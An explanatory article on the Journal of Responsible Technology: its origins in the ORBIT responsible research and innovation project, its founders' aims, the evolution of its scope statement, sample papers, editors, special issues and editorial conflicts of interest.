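# The Journal of Responsible Technology: founding aims, editorial policy and editorial board

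## What is the Journal of Responsible Technology, and where did it come from?

The *Journal of Responsible Technology* is a peer-reviewed academic journal about how people develop, use and govern technology, and how it affects individuals and societies. The scientific publisher Elsevier has issued it since 2020, and every article is free to read online. Its ISSN, the number libraries use to identify a periodical, is 2666-6596. It publishes four volumes a year, according to Elsevier's catalogue page, *Journal of Responsible Technology*. It had reached volume 24 by the end of 2025, according to the archive listings in *Journal of responsible technology* (2020), its entry in the ISSN Portal, the international register of periodicals.

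The founding co-editors-in-chief were Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford and Bernd Carsten Stahl, then of De Montfort University in Leicester. Their inaugural editorial, *The need for responsible technology* (2020), went online on 1 July 2020 but belongs to volume 1, dated October 2020, so the launch can be dated to either month. A Temple University news item from July 2020, *Assistant professor Andrew Iliadis joins editorial board* (2020), gave October as the planned date of the first issue.

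The Journal of Responsible Technology grew out of an earlier journal run by ORBIT, the Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (information and communications technology). ORBIT is a British venture that Oxford and De Montfort set up together. *The need for responsible technology* carries the copyright line "Published by Elsevier Ltd on behalf of ORBIT".

### Responsible research and innovation

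Responsible research and innovation, or RRI, is an approach in which researchers and innovators consider the social purposes and consequences of their work together with the people it affects, while they can still change it. Most writers in the field start from the philosopher René von Schomberg's definition. The phrase was already common in European policy papers when von Schomberg (2013) took it up in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, but nobody had agreed on its meaning. *International handbook on responsible innovation* (von Schomberg and Hankins, 2019) repeats his definition of RRI as "a transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive". The aim is for both the process of innovation and its products to be ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. The word "mutually" distinguishes RRI from review by an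 ethics committee, which approves or rejects a plan. In RRI, the people who build a thing and the people who will live with it are supposed to adjust to one another.

Research funders did much to spread the idea. It spread first in nanotechnology, then in geoengineering and synthetic biology, and later in computing. In Britain the main sponsor was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that funds most academic computing research. EPSRC formally committed to a framework for responsible innovation in October 2013, after four years of development. Richard Owen described that process in *The UK Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council’s Commitment to a Framework* (2014).

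That framework goes by the name AREA, for anticipate, reflect, engage, act. The handbook for ORBIT's *RRI Foundation Course* explains the four verbs roughly like this:

- Anticipate: describe the effects that might follow, intended or not, without trying to predict which of them will.
- Reflect: examine the purposes and motives of the research, along with its assumptions and areas of ignorance.
- Engage: open those visions and doubts to wider debate, with other disciplines and with the public.
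- Act: use what comes out of all this to change the direction of the research itself.

The handbook credits the framework in one place to work done for the council from 2010 onward, and in another to a 2013 paper by Jack Stilgoe, Owen and Phil Macnaghten. The two overlap, since Owen worked on both. EPSRC is now part of UKRI, whose *Responsible innovation* page still directs researchers to AREA.

AREA is general enough to apply to a chemistry laboratory, but computing researchers doubted that it suited their work. For *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2017), Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues interviewed leading computer scientists, postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students, EPSRC managers and representatives of professional bodies. Many welcomed questions that would help them think about their results, but they also raised objections, which the team grouped into "four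 Ps". The *product* objection was that nobody can foresee what software will be used for, because users and companies keep adapting it to new ends. *Process* concerned speed, since a program can go from release to mass use within a day, with little or no oversight. *People* referred to the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone accountable when dozens of contributors have each done a small part. *Purpose* concerned convergence, in which digital systems combine until it is hard to tell what any one of them is for.

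Crossing the four verbs with the four Ps gives a grid of sixteen boxes, each with prompts for a research team. ORBIT's 2018 version, the *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT*, moves the malleability of software from product to purpose and pairs product with ubiquity. The pairings are evidently looser than the tidy layout makes them look.

*Responsible Research in IT* (Nulli, Stahl and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of an "affective" device, a care robot that infers a person's mood from their heartbeat, posture or tone of voice and responds to it. Its designers might intend it to keep lonely elderly people company. The article includes only a few questions about the robot. With the prompts of ORBIT's grid filled in, the exercise would run something like this.

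The team anticipates by working out what could happen. It needs ethical approval, informed consent and a plan for the data before any trial, and these matter when the machine records the heartbeat of someone who lives alone. The team also writes scenarios for what happens to home care if such robots succeed and become common.

In reflection, the team questions its own work. Does it want to relieve loneliness, or is it looking for a use for a clever sensor? Who will have access to the stored data, and who takes responsibility if something goes wrong? Should the robot appear male or female? What if its owner starts treating it as a human being? Every box in this row includes the prompt "How could you do it differently?" For the robot, the answer might be a much simpler device that puts lonely people in touch with each other.

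To engage, the team lets older people, their relatives and care workers try a prototype, and asks them whether the project should be a priority at all. To act, it changes the project, for example by storing less data, dropping the mood detection, or keeping the plan flexible enough to change with later findings. A team that goes through the questions but still builds the robot it had always planned has done little more than consult people.

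Nulli and her co-authors added that RRI cannot predict the future or prevent every side effect. Jirotka and colleagues conceded that people in a pluralistic democracy do not agree on what counts as desirable, that a project can misuse public engagement for its own ends, and that RRI has its own values built in, so introducing it may set off power struggles.

The European Commission took a different approach to RRI, dividing it into six policy themes called "keys": ethics, science education, gender equality, open access, governance and public engagement. ORBIT's handbook reconciles the two schemes by treating AREA as the *how* of RRI and the keys as the *what*. The handbook uses "open access" and "open science" interchangeably for the same key. Jirotka and Stahl used "open science" in their editorial, and they had reason to raise the subject because the new journal would charge authors and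 the old one had not.

### ORBIT

ORBIT came out of the same research as the four Ps. From 2011, EPSRC funded a project called Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT, which included the interviews with computer scientists. According to the University of Oxford's *Framework for Responsible Research & Innovation in ICT* page, one of the project's aims was to create an observatory that would gather information and pass on good practice.

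EPSRC funding for that observatory began in January 2017, and its public launch was on 30 January 2018 at the Palace of Westminster. In *Building a better IT future*, Nulli names Jirotka and Stahl as ORBIT's leaders and Martin de Heaver as its managing director. De Montfort University's *DMU and Oxford University to lead significant new technology ethics project* described ORBIT's services at the time as workshops, training courses, help with grant proposals, online resources and research on RRI.

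Training became the core of ORBIT's work. In 2018 EPSRC made RRI training compulsory for all doctoral students in its call for new Centres for Doctoral Training, which gave ORBIT a steady supply of clients. De Montfort later submitted *Responsible research and innovation in the digital age* (2017) to the national assessment of university research. In that entry, the university valued the ORBIT project at £450,000 and reported that about 1,000 doctoral students had been trained across 22 such centres.

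The grant ended on 31 December 2021 according to the University of Oxford's *ORBIT* page, or in January 2022 according to ORBIT itself. By then, a company had been set up to continue the work. *Company Overview for ORBIT RRI LIMITED (13059639)*, from Companies House, the official register of British companies, gives its incorporation date as 3 December 2020 and classes it as a private company limited by guarantee, without share capital.

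As a company limited by guarantee, ORBIT-RRI Ltd has no shares to own. It has members, who vote on its affairs and each promise a fixed sum if it fails. By ORBIT's own account there are five: De Montfort, Oxford and three of the directors. Companies House's *People for ORBIT RRI LIMITED (13059639)* listed four directors in April 2024, de Heaver, Stuart Hilton, Jirotka and Stahl, all in post since the day of incorporation. Several descriptions nevertheless use the word "owned". Jirotka and Stahl wrote in July 2020 of a non-profit company "owned by" their two universities, and Stahl's entry in *Author Biographies* has the same phrase. This overstates the position of the universities, which hold two of the five memberships.

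ORBIT is a very small company, with five employees and net assets of just under £20,000 at the end of July 2024, according to *Orbit Rri Limited*, Endole's summary of its filings. As of 2026, it sells training and consultancy to universities, doctoral centres and industrial research teams, and says it puts any surplus into free guides and self-assessment tools. It reports working relationships with more than 25 British universities. On its profile on the course platform Udemy, it claims to have trained over 6,000 researchers at 32 institutions. Jirotka and Stahl are still listed on its website as co-investigators.

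### The ORBIT Journal

The journal's predecessor was the *ORBIT Journal*, an online periodical meant to give ICT researchers interested in RRI a place to exchange ideas. It was platinum open access, so neither readers nor authors paid. De Montfort called it "newly launched" in a January 2018 news item, but the ISSN Portal's *ORBIT journal (Leicester)* (2017) dates its first issue to 2017. That entry lists De Montfort University as the publisher and the frequency as quarterly. *ORBIT Journal* (2018), an entry in the DOAJ directory of open-access periodicals, lists ORBIT itself as the publisher. The difference probably means little, since ORBIT was not a separate legal entity before December 2020.

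Neither entry names an editor. The likeliest candidates are Stahl and Jirotka, who led the project. They introduced the periodical to its readers in *The ORBIT Journal*, and Stahl went on to write editorials for it. One of these, *RRI in Industry* (2018), dealt with a difficulty for RRI, which grew up in publicly funded research even though private companies do much of the research and most of the work of bringing products to market. Drawing on a European project called Responsible-Industry, Stahl asked how to express RRI in terms companies already use and what part ORBIT could play.

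The journal also published case studies from outside Britain and outside the ORBIT circle. In *Practicing Responsible Research and Innovation in a crowdsourcing project in Norway*, Fossum, Barkved and Throne-Holst (2019) wrote about environmental research that relied on contributions from the public. They discussed, among other things, how flexible the digital tools should be and how researchers might form alliances with public officials, and they proposed an extension of the RRI framework based on this work. The founders of the new journal would later ask contributors for similar work, with a practical focus on a named project and some theory.

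The *ORBIT Journal* seems to have stopped before its successor opened. The last issue on the register is volume 2, number 2, of 2019, and the cataloguers mark the title as ceased and "continued by" the *Journal of Responsible Technology*. They last looked at an issue in September 2019, so they may have missed a later one, but even then the two journals did not overlap for long. Jirotka and Stahl explained that a small team with limited resources had struggled to run a modern peer-review system, and that the journal needed a professional publisher to survive.

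### ORBIT's link to the journal today

ORBIT now describes itself as "an academic partner of the Elsevier-published Journal of Responsible Technology". The phrase is vague, and the other evidence does little to clarify it. The ISSN Portal lists Elsevier as publisher and ORBIT as "corporate contributor", a cataloguing term for an organisation with some responsibility for a work. Elsevier's catalogue page does not mention ORBIT.

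The 2020 copyright line is the strongest sign of a formal tie. Publishers commonly print "on behalf of" when they produce a journal for a learned society or an institute. In many such arrangements the society owns the title and appoints the editors, but in others the publisher owns the title and the society lends its name. The line alone does not show which applies here. The editorial went online five months before ORBIT-RRI Ltd was incorporated, so "ORBIT" in the copyright line can only have meant the project, which in law presumably meant the two universities behind it. The register entries and ORBIT's website do not show whether the universities later passed any rights to the company.

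None of these sources shows that ORBIT owns the journal or has a say in its editorial decisions. ORBIT's account of its finances is weak evidence against ownership, since it mentions income from training and consultancy but none from a journal. The documented link is that the two academics who led ORBIT founded the journal and were its first editors-in-chief. Both were still directors of ORBIT's company in April 2024.

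## What did the founders want it to publish, and how has its scope changed?

Jirotka and Stahl set out their plans for the journal in a two-page paper, *The need for responsible technology*. They start with the old description of human beings as tool-using animals. People make tools, and the tools then change how people live. Citing Hannah Arendt, Jacques Ellul and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, the editors conclude that technology is never a neutral object outside us, but shapes what people can do, how they see the world and what kind of society they have.

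The editors draw on ancient Greek philosophy to explain what this shaping should be for. In that philosophy, people seek happiness and the point of ethics is to promote human flourishing. The journal's guiding question is therefore how technology can promote human flourishing.

They add that they "do not presume a particular ethical, social or political position". That is hard to hold to, because making flourishing the measure already sides with a tradition that goes back to Aristotle. A philosopher who starts from rights or duties would put the question differently. The statement is better read as a promise that contributors may argue from any position. In practice, flourishing is probably too vague a standard to deter many of them.

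For Jirotka and Stahl, the practical questions about "responsible technology" concern how people and institutions conceive, design, deploy and use technologies, and whether the results help or harm human happiness. They say they do not mean a machine that answers for what it does. Their examples are Edward Snowden's revelations about state surveillance, the use of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and the British government's decision, in the weeks when they were writing, to drop its own Covid-19 contact-tracing technology in favour of one from large internet companies.

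Cases like these involve many parties, and the editors suggest thinking of responsibility as "a network of closely intertwined relationships", an idea from a 2017 paper that Stahl co-wrote. They do not work through an example, but the tracing app illustrates the idea. A health ministry has a duty to slow the epidemic, programmers have a duty to protect the data, the phone companies decide what the app can do, and citizens may feel obliged to install it. These obligations depend on one another. A citizen has less reason to install the app if the ministry will not explain who sees the data.

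In *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, Stahl (2023) later developed a similar idea for AI. He argued that work on AI ethics concentrates on specific problems and neglects the wider "ecosystem" of connected systems. He proposed a higher-level "meta-responsibility" to describe what would make such an ecosystem responsible.

The editors' case for urgency is mostly about digital technology. They describe software as "logically malleable", a term from the philosopher James Moor, so its eventual uses are even harder to predict than those of other new technologies. Their example is facial recognition, which can support disabled people, a use everyone welcomes, but can also serve commerce or warfare, where it is highly contested. Computer scientists had already raised this unpredictability as an objection to RRI in the interviews behind the four Ps.

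### What the editors asked of authors

The editors invited conceptual and empirical papers from computing, engineering, social science, philosophy, law and other fields, and hoped for work that crossed these disciplines. They therefore asked authors to avoid jargon and define their concepts, so that a lawyer can follow an engineer's paper, and to explain how they reached their results, because a method that is standard in one discipline may be unfamiliar in another.

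The founders particularly wanted practical insight. They agreed with the saying that nothing is more practical than a good theory, but added that not every theory is practically relevant and asked contributors to consider how to tell which ones are. They also wanted to know who drives particular technological agendas and which trade-offs between interests lie behind the results. They admitted that charging authors would be contentious, then invited papers on fairness, distribution and justice in technology, including the economic setting in which people use it.

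The editorial contains no test of practical relevance. A reasonable test is whether a designer, an official or a company could do something differently after reading a paper.

### Two scope statements

An early version of the journal's scope statement survives on an undated University of Oxford page. It was in use by 6 May 2020, when the Italian foundation Fondazione Bassetti published a notice titled *Journal of Responsible Innovation* (2020) that contains its central phrase. The notice summarises an editorial by Erik Fisher, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, who had listed the coming launch of the *Journal of Responsible Technology* among recent developments in the field. The later version was on Elsevier's catalogue page in June 2026.

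| | Early statement (by May 2020) | Elsevier's site (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How to identify and address ethical and social concerns | How to develop, deploy and use technologies responsibly |
| Subject | RRI in ICT and related technologies | A "broad view of responsible technology" |
| Age of the technology | Emerging | Emerging, new and existing |
| Disciplines | Computer ethics, philosophy of technology, science and technology studies, technology assessment | Natural sciences, technology research, social sciences, humanities |
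| Topics listed | None separately | Culture and geography; social, political, legal and economic influences; sustainability; inclusion and diversity; ethics, policy and governance |
| Papers it favours | Those with practical applications | Those with practical applications, and literature reviews |
| Methods and formats | A broad range of theories and methods | The same, plus emerging methods and unusual formats such as design fiction |
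| Features advertised | Double-blind review, gold open access | The same, plus an interdisciplinary and international board |

The largest change is that the later statement no longer mentions RRI or ICT, and no longer names computer ethics or technology assessment (the systematic study of a technology's likely effects) as fields. Ethics is now part of the last item in a list of topics. A paper on battery recycling would have been a poor fit for the first version but suits the second.

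The word "existing" in the later wording also extends the scope to technologies long in use, whereas RRI is about steering an innovation while people can still change it.

Two of the additions, literature reviews and design fiction, are types of paper. A literature review gathers and assesses existing research. In design fiction, the author invents a product or scene from a possible future so that people can debate it before anyone builds it.

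The journal's aims have widened less than the table suggests, because the editorial of July 2020 was already broader than that year's scope statement. Jirotka and Stahl invited scientific and technical disciplines in general, asked about justice, and ended with the flourishing of people and "their social and natural environment". The Temple University news item of the same month also described the aims as scholarship on the relationship between humans and technology as well as on RRI. The early scope statement seems to have been inherited from ORBIT, whose public funding was for ICT. The later statement is closer to the editorial, but it adds literature reviews and design fiction, which appear in neither 2020 text.

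None of these documents shows when the scope changed. A DOAJ record of 25 October 2021 still listed the keywords "responsible research and innovation", "computer ethics", "philosophy of technology" and "artificial intelligence". The first three match the early statement, but this is only weak evidence that the statement still applied, because publishers do not always update directory entries. Neither scope statement mentions artificial intelligence, although much of what the journal publishes is about it.

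### The neighbouring journals

The editors acknowledged that other journals already covered the area and named five: *Ethics and Information Technology*, the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*, the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, *Philosophy and Technology*, and *Science and Engineering Ethics*. They justified adding a sixth by arguing that the subject's growing importance and the speed of innovation "call for a rich and varied ecosystem". That argument would support almost any new journal in the field equally well, so only its scope can distinguish this one.

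The *Journal of Responsible Technology* differs fairly clearly from *Ethics and Information Technology*, whose *Aims and scope* page in April 2024 described a dialogue between moral philosophy and ICT. *Ethics and Information Technology* welcomed work in technology assessment, law, anthropology and public policy, but also in the history of ideas, and expressed no preference for practical applications. It would suit a philosopher analysing the concept of privacy, while a team reporting on a trial with users would more naturally try the *Journal of Responsible Technology*.

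The *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, founded in 2014, is much closer in scope to the *Journal of Responsible Technology*. As of May 2024, its overview page defined its subject as the "normative governance, practice, and assessment of knowledge-based innovation", and the journal invited humanists, social scientists, lawyers, natural scientists and engineers. For its tenth anniversary, the editors reviewed just over 300 of its articles. Their paper, *Responsible innovation scholarship*, lists the approaches used in them, including the AREA framework, RRI, technology assessment, living labs, social labs and sustainability. All of these would also suit the newer journal.

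In 2020, its focus on ICT set the *Journal of Responsible Technology* apart from the older *Journal of Responsible Innovation*. The journal dropped that focus in its 2026 scope statement. Design fiction does not set it apart either, since the older journal accepts dialogues, creative non-fiction and photo-essays. Free access was a difference at the launch, but the older journal became fully open access in 2021. The main remaining difference is that one journal covers technology and the other innovation, so a study of how people live with a technology that nobody is currently changing fits the newer journal better.

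### What the journal has printed

Five papers are too few to represent a journal in its seventh year, but they give some idea of how its authors have interpreted the aims. The most conventional is *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI* (Rahman, Babiker and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people weigh the risks and benefits of an AI system when they judge its ethics. In late 2023, the researchers questioned 639 adults, 323 from the Arab Gulf states and 316 from the UK, about scenarios with a cleaning robot or a smart car. The scenarios varied in how much the machine did by itself and how serious a failure would be. For each one, respondents rated the risks, the likely benefits and their own ethical concern.

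People who saw more risk were more ethically concerned in all four scenarios and both samples, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.67. Those who expected benefits tended to be less concerned, most clearly among British respondents when a failure would be serious.

Rahman and colleagues also conclude that, in these high-stakes scenarios, expected benefits weaken the link between risk and ethical concern. Their tables seem to show the opposite. The term that combines risk and benefit is positive in both high-stakes scenarios and in both samples (0.12 to 0.19), which usually means that the link is stronger among people who expect more benefit. The effects are small either way. The sample sizes are also puzzling, because the team writes that each person rated two of the four scenarios, but the high-stakes regressions include more than 300 people per scenario in each sample, which is nearly everyone.

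The paper meets the request for interdisciplinary work, with authors from an engineering college in Qatar and a psychology department in Bournemouth. It also gives practical advice, mainly that anyone introducing an AI system should present its drawbacks along with its benefits. But the survey did not test such messages, and the support for that advice comes from an earlier study of customers and chatbots.

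*Between ancestors and algorithms* (Maccaro, Audia and colleagues, 2026) is about chatbots, voice clones and avatars that imitate the dead. One example is Joshua Barbeau, who used a service called Project December to simulate text conversations with his dead fiancée. The service used credits, so the length of the simulated relationship depended partly on payment.

The team uses philosophical argument and fieldwork in Benin to examine what RRI misses in such cases. In the Vodun traditions there, a dead person becomes an ancestor through rituals that families and specialists carry out in a set order. Mourning is communal and limited in time. The team argues that RRI, as usually practised, covers privacy, data misuse and user feedback but overlooks all this. It proposes "ritual responsibility", a duty on those who make and regulate these products to respect a society's customs for dealing with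 death. In practice this would involve a "grief impact assessment", collective consent and culturally meaningful time limits.

A developer or regulator could act on those proposals, so the paper passes the practical test. The evidence for them is less direct, because the fieldwork seems to have been mainly about how people in Benin combine medical and spiritual care. It can show that another way of mourning exists, but not how a chatbot would affect it. Maccaro and colleagues call their method "intercultural normative reconstruction", the kind of phrase the founders hoped to avoid, but they explain it step by step, as the founders asked.

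The digital afterlife has become something of a speciality for the journal. Editage lists two more of its papers on the subject from the first half of 2026. One is about how various stakeholders would govern the field. *Deadbot ethics: A review and analysis of current research* is a literature review, a type of paper that the later scope statement specifically invites.

Two other papers are about places where people try out innovations together. Raúl Tabarés Gutiérrez and Alejandra Boni wrote about social labs, in which people with different stakes in a problem experiment with responses to it. They use lessons from practice to argue that such labs can help people anticipate the social effects of new technologies, according to *New publication*, a notice from the innovation policy consortium TIPC. A second summary, Transformations Community's *Responsible Innovation Ecosystems Through Social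 Labs*, puts more weight on relationships and local conditions, in contrast to expert-led innovation. Neither summary includes details of the labs or evidence of how well they worked.

Stefan Böschen, René von Schomberg and Julia Backhaus did something similar for living labs, where researchers develop technologies with users in everyday settings. According to *Publication*, a notice from KHK c:o/re, the Aachen research centre that Böschen directs, they reviewed twenty years of such labs and examined how to build RRI into engineering work there. Maccaro and her co-authors also built their 2026 argument around RRI, so it evidently still has a place in the journal, even though the scope statement doesn't mention it.

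### Machines as responsible agents

In 2020 Jirotka and Stahl accepted that technology such as artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, might one day count as a bearer of responsibility. They called this "currently a marginal question", mainly because existing technology was nowhere near having the necessary capabilities. This reasoning left room for the journal to return to the subject if technology advanced.

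The closest paper is *Enabling ethics mechanisms in the governance of algorithmic artificial persons (ALAP)*, by Padmanabhan Poti, Stanton and Stevens (2026). They reviewed the principles, standards and checklists that governments and companies have produced for autonomous AI systems, and identified eleven gaps. To fill these gaps, they propose an "anticipatory general ethics library", a shared stock of norms and rules for autonomous systems in any field. It would be available through an online service so that different systems could work from compatible rules.

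The library is still a conceptual model. Padmanabhan Poti and colleagues want further discussion to verify it before anyone builds and validates a prototype, so it offers designers and regulators little to use yet. The abstract, which uses five abbreviations, is also far from the plain language the founders asked for.

The proposal in the abstract is about how people should govern autonomous systems. The abstract contains no argument that such a system could itself be answerable for what it does, although the word "persons" in the title suggests one. None of the other recent titles on Editage's list addresses that question. Maccaro and her colleagues write about machines that imitate particular people, but they too place the duties on those who design and regulate the machines.

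## Who edits the journal, and from which disciplines?

The founding co-editors-in-chief, Jirotka and Stahl, both worked in computer science departments when the journal opened, according to the affiliations on their editorial. They study how computing affects the people and organisations that use it, which is not conventional computer science.

Bernd Carsten Stahl works on the philosophy and ethics of information systems, the study of how organisations use computers. He studied for his doctorate at the University of Witten/Herdecke in Germany. From 2000 to 2003 he lectured at University College Dublin, in a post split between the German department and the Department of Information Systems. He then joined De Montfort University and directed its Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility from July 2010 to September 2022. According to the University of Nottingham's *Bernd Stahl* page, he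 moved to its School of Computer Science in October 2022 as Professor of Critical Research in Technology. There he leads the Responsible Digital Futures research group and helps teach professional ethics to computing students. From 2013 to 2023 he also worked on the Human Brain Project, a large EU-funded research programme.

Marina Jirotka is professor of human-centred computing at Oxford, and Oxford's computer science department lists the inaugural editorial under that field. Researchers in human-centred computing start by studying the people who use a system and what they do with it. The interviews with computer scientists that produced the "four Ps" were this kind of research. Jirotka and Stahl also led ORBIT and became directors of its company.

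### The editors since 2020

The journal's current editors are hard to identify. The newest evidence is the *Call for Associate Editors* that was on the website of Stahl's group, Responsible Digital Futures, in November 2026. The call is undated but cannot be older than the group, which started in 2022. At most journals, an associate editor handles a share of the submissions, finds reviewers and recommends decisions to the editors-in-chief. The call therefore suggests that the editors wanted more people to handle papers, and its place on the group's site suggests that Stahl was still closely involved.

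Stahl was still promoting the journal in March 2026. In *Special Issue of the Journal of Smart Cities and Society*, an email to his group's mailing list, he passed on a colleague's invitation to write for a different journal, but the picture in his signature linked to the *Journal of Responsible Technology* (Stahl, 2026). The signature gave his post at Nottingham and no editorial title. He is probably still one of the editors, but an email signature is poor evidence of this. The editors-in-chief at the end of 2026 remain unconfirmed, and the journal's board page on Elsevier's site is the place to check.

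The evidence for Jirotka is older, dating from July 2020, when Klein College of Media and Communication at Temple University in Philadelphia identified her and Stahl as co-editors-in-chief. Whether she still holds the post is also unconfirmed. Its absence from a public profile would not show that she has left, because academics often omit editorial posts from their profiles. For example, the biography and research summary on Stahl's Nottingham page do not mention the journal, although he helped to found it.

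Steven Umbrello became managing editor on 1 July 2021, according to TU Delft's research portal, which listed no end date as of April 2024. A managing editor usually runs a journal day to day, while the editors-in-chief decide its direction. Umbrello, a philosopher of technology, has written a good deal on value sensitive design, a method for building people's values into a technology from the start. He now applies the theology of Bernard Lonergan, a Canadian Jesuit, to artificial intelligence.

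There is some evidence that he stayed on after April 2024. An undated author biography on the site of the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln lists the *Journal of Responsible Technology* among those he edits. The biography was probably written after that month, because it describes his post at the Bruno Kessler Foundation, a research institute in Trento, as a former one, and he still gave the foundation as an affiliation in an editorial of April 2024.

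By contrast, Steven Umbrello's profile on the website of 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, did not list the journal among those he edits as of November 2026. It lists the *International Journal of Technoethics* and *Etica & Politica*, but it also omits the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, which the bookseller's biography includes. The list may be only a selection, so the profile is weak evidence of whether he has left the journal.

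### The founding board

The first editorial board had 29 members. One was Andrew Iliadis, then an assistant professor at Klein College, who joined after answering an open call for applications. The open call matters a little because the journal grew out of one project and could easily have filled its board with people connected to that project. How many of the 29 joined through the call is unknown.

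Klein College said Iliadis would help the co-editors and the rest of the board set up the journal's administrative practices and refine its focus, and would use his contacts to publicise its aims. These tasks are part of starting a journal. Board members at most journals also review papers, and Iliadis may well have done so, but the college did not list reviewing among his tasks.

His research at the time was on embodied computing (devices people wear or carry inside their bodies) and semantic computing, which organises data by what it means. He hoped to steer the journal towards misinformation, fake news and public health crises. By April 2024, the *Editors* page of the publisher Springer also listed him as associate editor for continental philosophy and media studies at *Philosophy & Technology*, one of the neighbouring journals the founders had named.

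Klein College did not name the other 28 board members. One member from an American media school is too small a sample to show which disciplines and countries the board represents, or to confirm or contradict Elsevier's current description of it as interdisciplinary and international.

### Guest editors and special issues

Much of the journal's disciplinary range may depend on guest editors, who are not on its permanent staff. For a special issue, they choose a theme, write the call for papers and say what sort of author they want.

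An early special issue covered accountability mechanisms, the practical arrangements that make somebody answer for what a system does. The call asked for papers between 1 February and 30 June 2021. WU Vienna's *CfP* lists five guest editors: Ben Wagner of TU Delft, Jat Singh of Cambridge, Frank Pallas of TU Berlin, Florian Cech of TU Vienna and Soheil Human of WU Vienna, a university of economics and business. They complained that researchers discussed transparency and responsibility at length but seldom proposed a specific mechanism or tested whether one worked. They wanted technical, organisational and legal papers, along with work from science and technology studies. Suitable subjects included automated decisions, public-sector systems and the design of interfaces that promote accountability. The University of Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute also published the call, as *Special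 Issue of the Journal of Responsible Technology*.

Authors had to follow the journal's standard guide and submit through its usual online system, but they sent questions about submissions or the review process to the guest editors, at Wagner's address in Delft. The guest editors therefore seem to have run the review from day to day. It is unclear whether they or the permanent editors made the final decision on each paper, since the call did not cover this.

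"Coded Ethics", from 2024, had two guest editors, both at Maastricht University. Danielle Shanley, the executive guest editor, was in the philosophy department, and Tricia Griffin was in the Faculty of Science and Engineering. In a call for papers carried on the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list, they asked for first-hand accounts of how people make decisions when they develop or use AI, and ruled out papers about how algorithms decide. They were interested in "veiled ethical agency", their term for ethical choices that look purely technical, sometimes even to the people who make them.

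For instance, a developer who sets the threshold at which a fraud detector flags a benefit claim also determines how many honest claimants will come under suspicion, even though the choice looks like a matter of tuning.

Shanley and Griffin gave preference to papers by mixed teams, such as data scientists writing with sociologists, though they also welcomed papers from a single discipline. This went further than the founders' general wish for interdisciplinary work, because it favoured papers based on who wrote them. It is an imprecise test, since a lone author can know two fields and a mixed team can simply split the work by field. It is also hard to apply under double-blind review, because reviewers cannot see who is on the team, so the guest editors presumably had to apply it themselves.

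Authors had two months to submit, from 30 July to 30 September 2024, and the guest editors planned to announce acceptances by 20 December. That left less than twelve weeks for review and any revision, although the dates in the call were tentative.

The special issue on digital humanism, also from 2024, was much more philosophical. Digital humanism is a loose movement whose supporters want human values to guide digital technology. Its best-known text is the Vienna Manifesto, which came out of a 2019 workshop. In their editorial introducing the issue, Lingua, Serrano and colleagues (2024) traced the idea through French and German writing to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft and IBM signed in 2020 with a United Nations agency and an Italian ministry.

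All four guest editors, Graziano Lingua, Gemma Serrano, Francesco Striano and Umbrello, belonged to the digital humanism department of the Collège des Bernardins in Paris. All but Serrano also worked in the philosophy and education department at the University of Turin.

The guest editors introduced seven papers, several of which criticised the movement. Federica Buongiorno and Xenia Chiaramonte argued that it treats humanity as homogeneous and focuses on the individual, which suits a neoliberal view of society. Antonio Lucci and Andrea Osti objected that it assumes settled, urban life is the human norm. Maurizio Ferraris disagreed with both the movement and its critics, and thought that putting values into an algorithm was as futile as moralising the knives that killed Caesar. The guest editors themselves conceded "a certain Eurocentrism" in the tradition.

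The issue was open to disagreement but drew mainly on philosophy and neighbouring fields. The other two calls were also aimed at programmers and lawyers, or at teams that included them. This suggests that the journal's mix of disciplines varies a good deal with who proposes the theme. The digital humanism issue also shows that a guest editor can come from within the journal. Its editorial went online on 3 April 2024, and TU Delft's page still listed Umbrello as managing editor that month.

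### Editors who write in their own journal

Ordinary editorials are uncontroversial, but problems arise when an editorial makes a scholarly argument of its own, or when an editor submits a research paper that colleagues on the journal must judge.

Stahl and three colleagues wrote the editorial *Responsibility of/in digital transformation* (Zimmer, Järveläinen and colleagues, 2023). Digital transformation is the process by which digital technology changes how an organisation or society works, usually with the aim of improving it. The team objects that most research judges such changes by their market success, such as new revenue or customers, which makes a company responsible to its shareholders and hardly anyone else.

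They distinguish two kinds of responsibility. The responsibility *of* digital transformation concerns its results, which they would measure against the UN's sustainable development goals and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They choose these because a company cannot survey everyone its technology might affect, and because documents with democratic or legal legitimacy are less arbitrary than values it picks for itself. The responsibility *in* digital transformation concerns the process. The people involved agree on criteria, regularly check the results against them, and make changes when the results fall short. They must also be open about trade-offs. An environmental charity that campaigns online against climate change, for instance, relies on equipment that produces greenhouse gases. The piece ends with fourteen research questions, seven on each kind of responsibility.

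This is more like a position paper than a typical introduction to an issue. It also takes a firmer stance than the founders did in 2020, when they declined to presume any ethical or political position.

The authors declare that they "have no conflict of interest". Stahl lists only his Nottingham affiliation, so someone who read only this editorial would not learn that he had founded the journal or that he was a director of ORBIT's company. That company sells training in responsible innovation, which the editorial recommends as a framework for research on digital transformation. The connection is fairly remote, since the authors ask for more research and do not promote any service, but they could easily have disclosed both roles in a sentence.

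The reference list is less concerning. Six of its 45 entries are by one or more of the four authors, which is normal for specialists. None of the 45 is from the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, so the editorial did not raise the journal's citation count.

Serrano, Striano and Umbrello were three of the four editors of the digital humanism issue, and they also wrote one of its seven papers, *Digital Humanism as a Bottom-Up Ethics*. In it they propose that developers find out people's values through dialogue with the groups concerned, rather than starting from a manifesto. In the editorial, they and Lingua mention that three of the editors are among the contributors. They also praise the paper as "an innovative take on digital humanism" and call its framework "more adaptable and comprehensive" than approaches like the Vienna Manifesto's. The version of the editorial that went online in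 April 2024 has no statement of competing interests and no explanation of who handled the paper's review.

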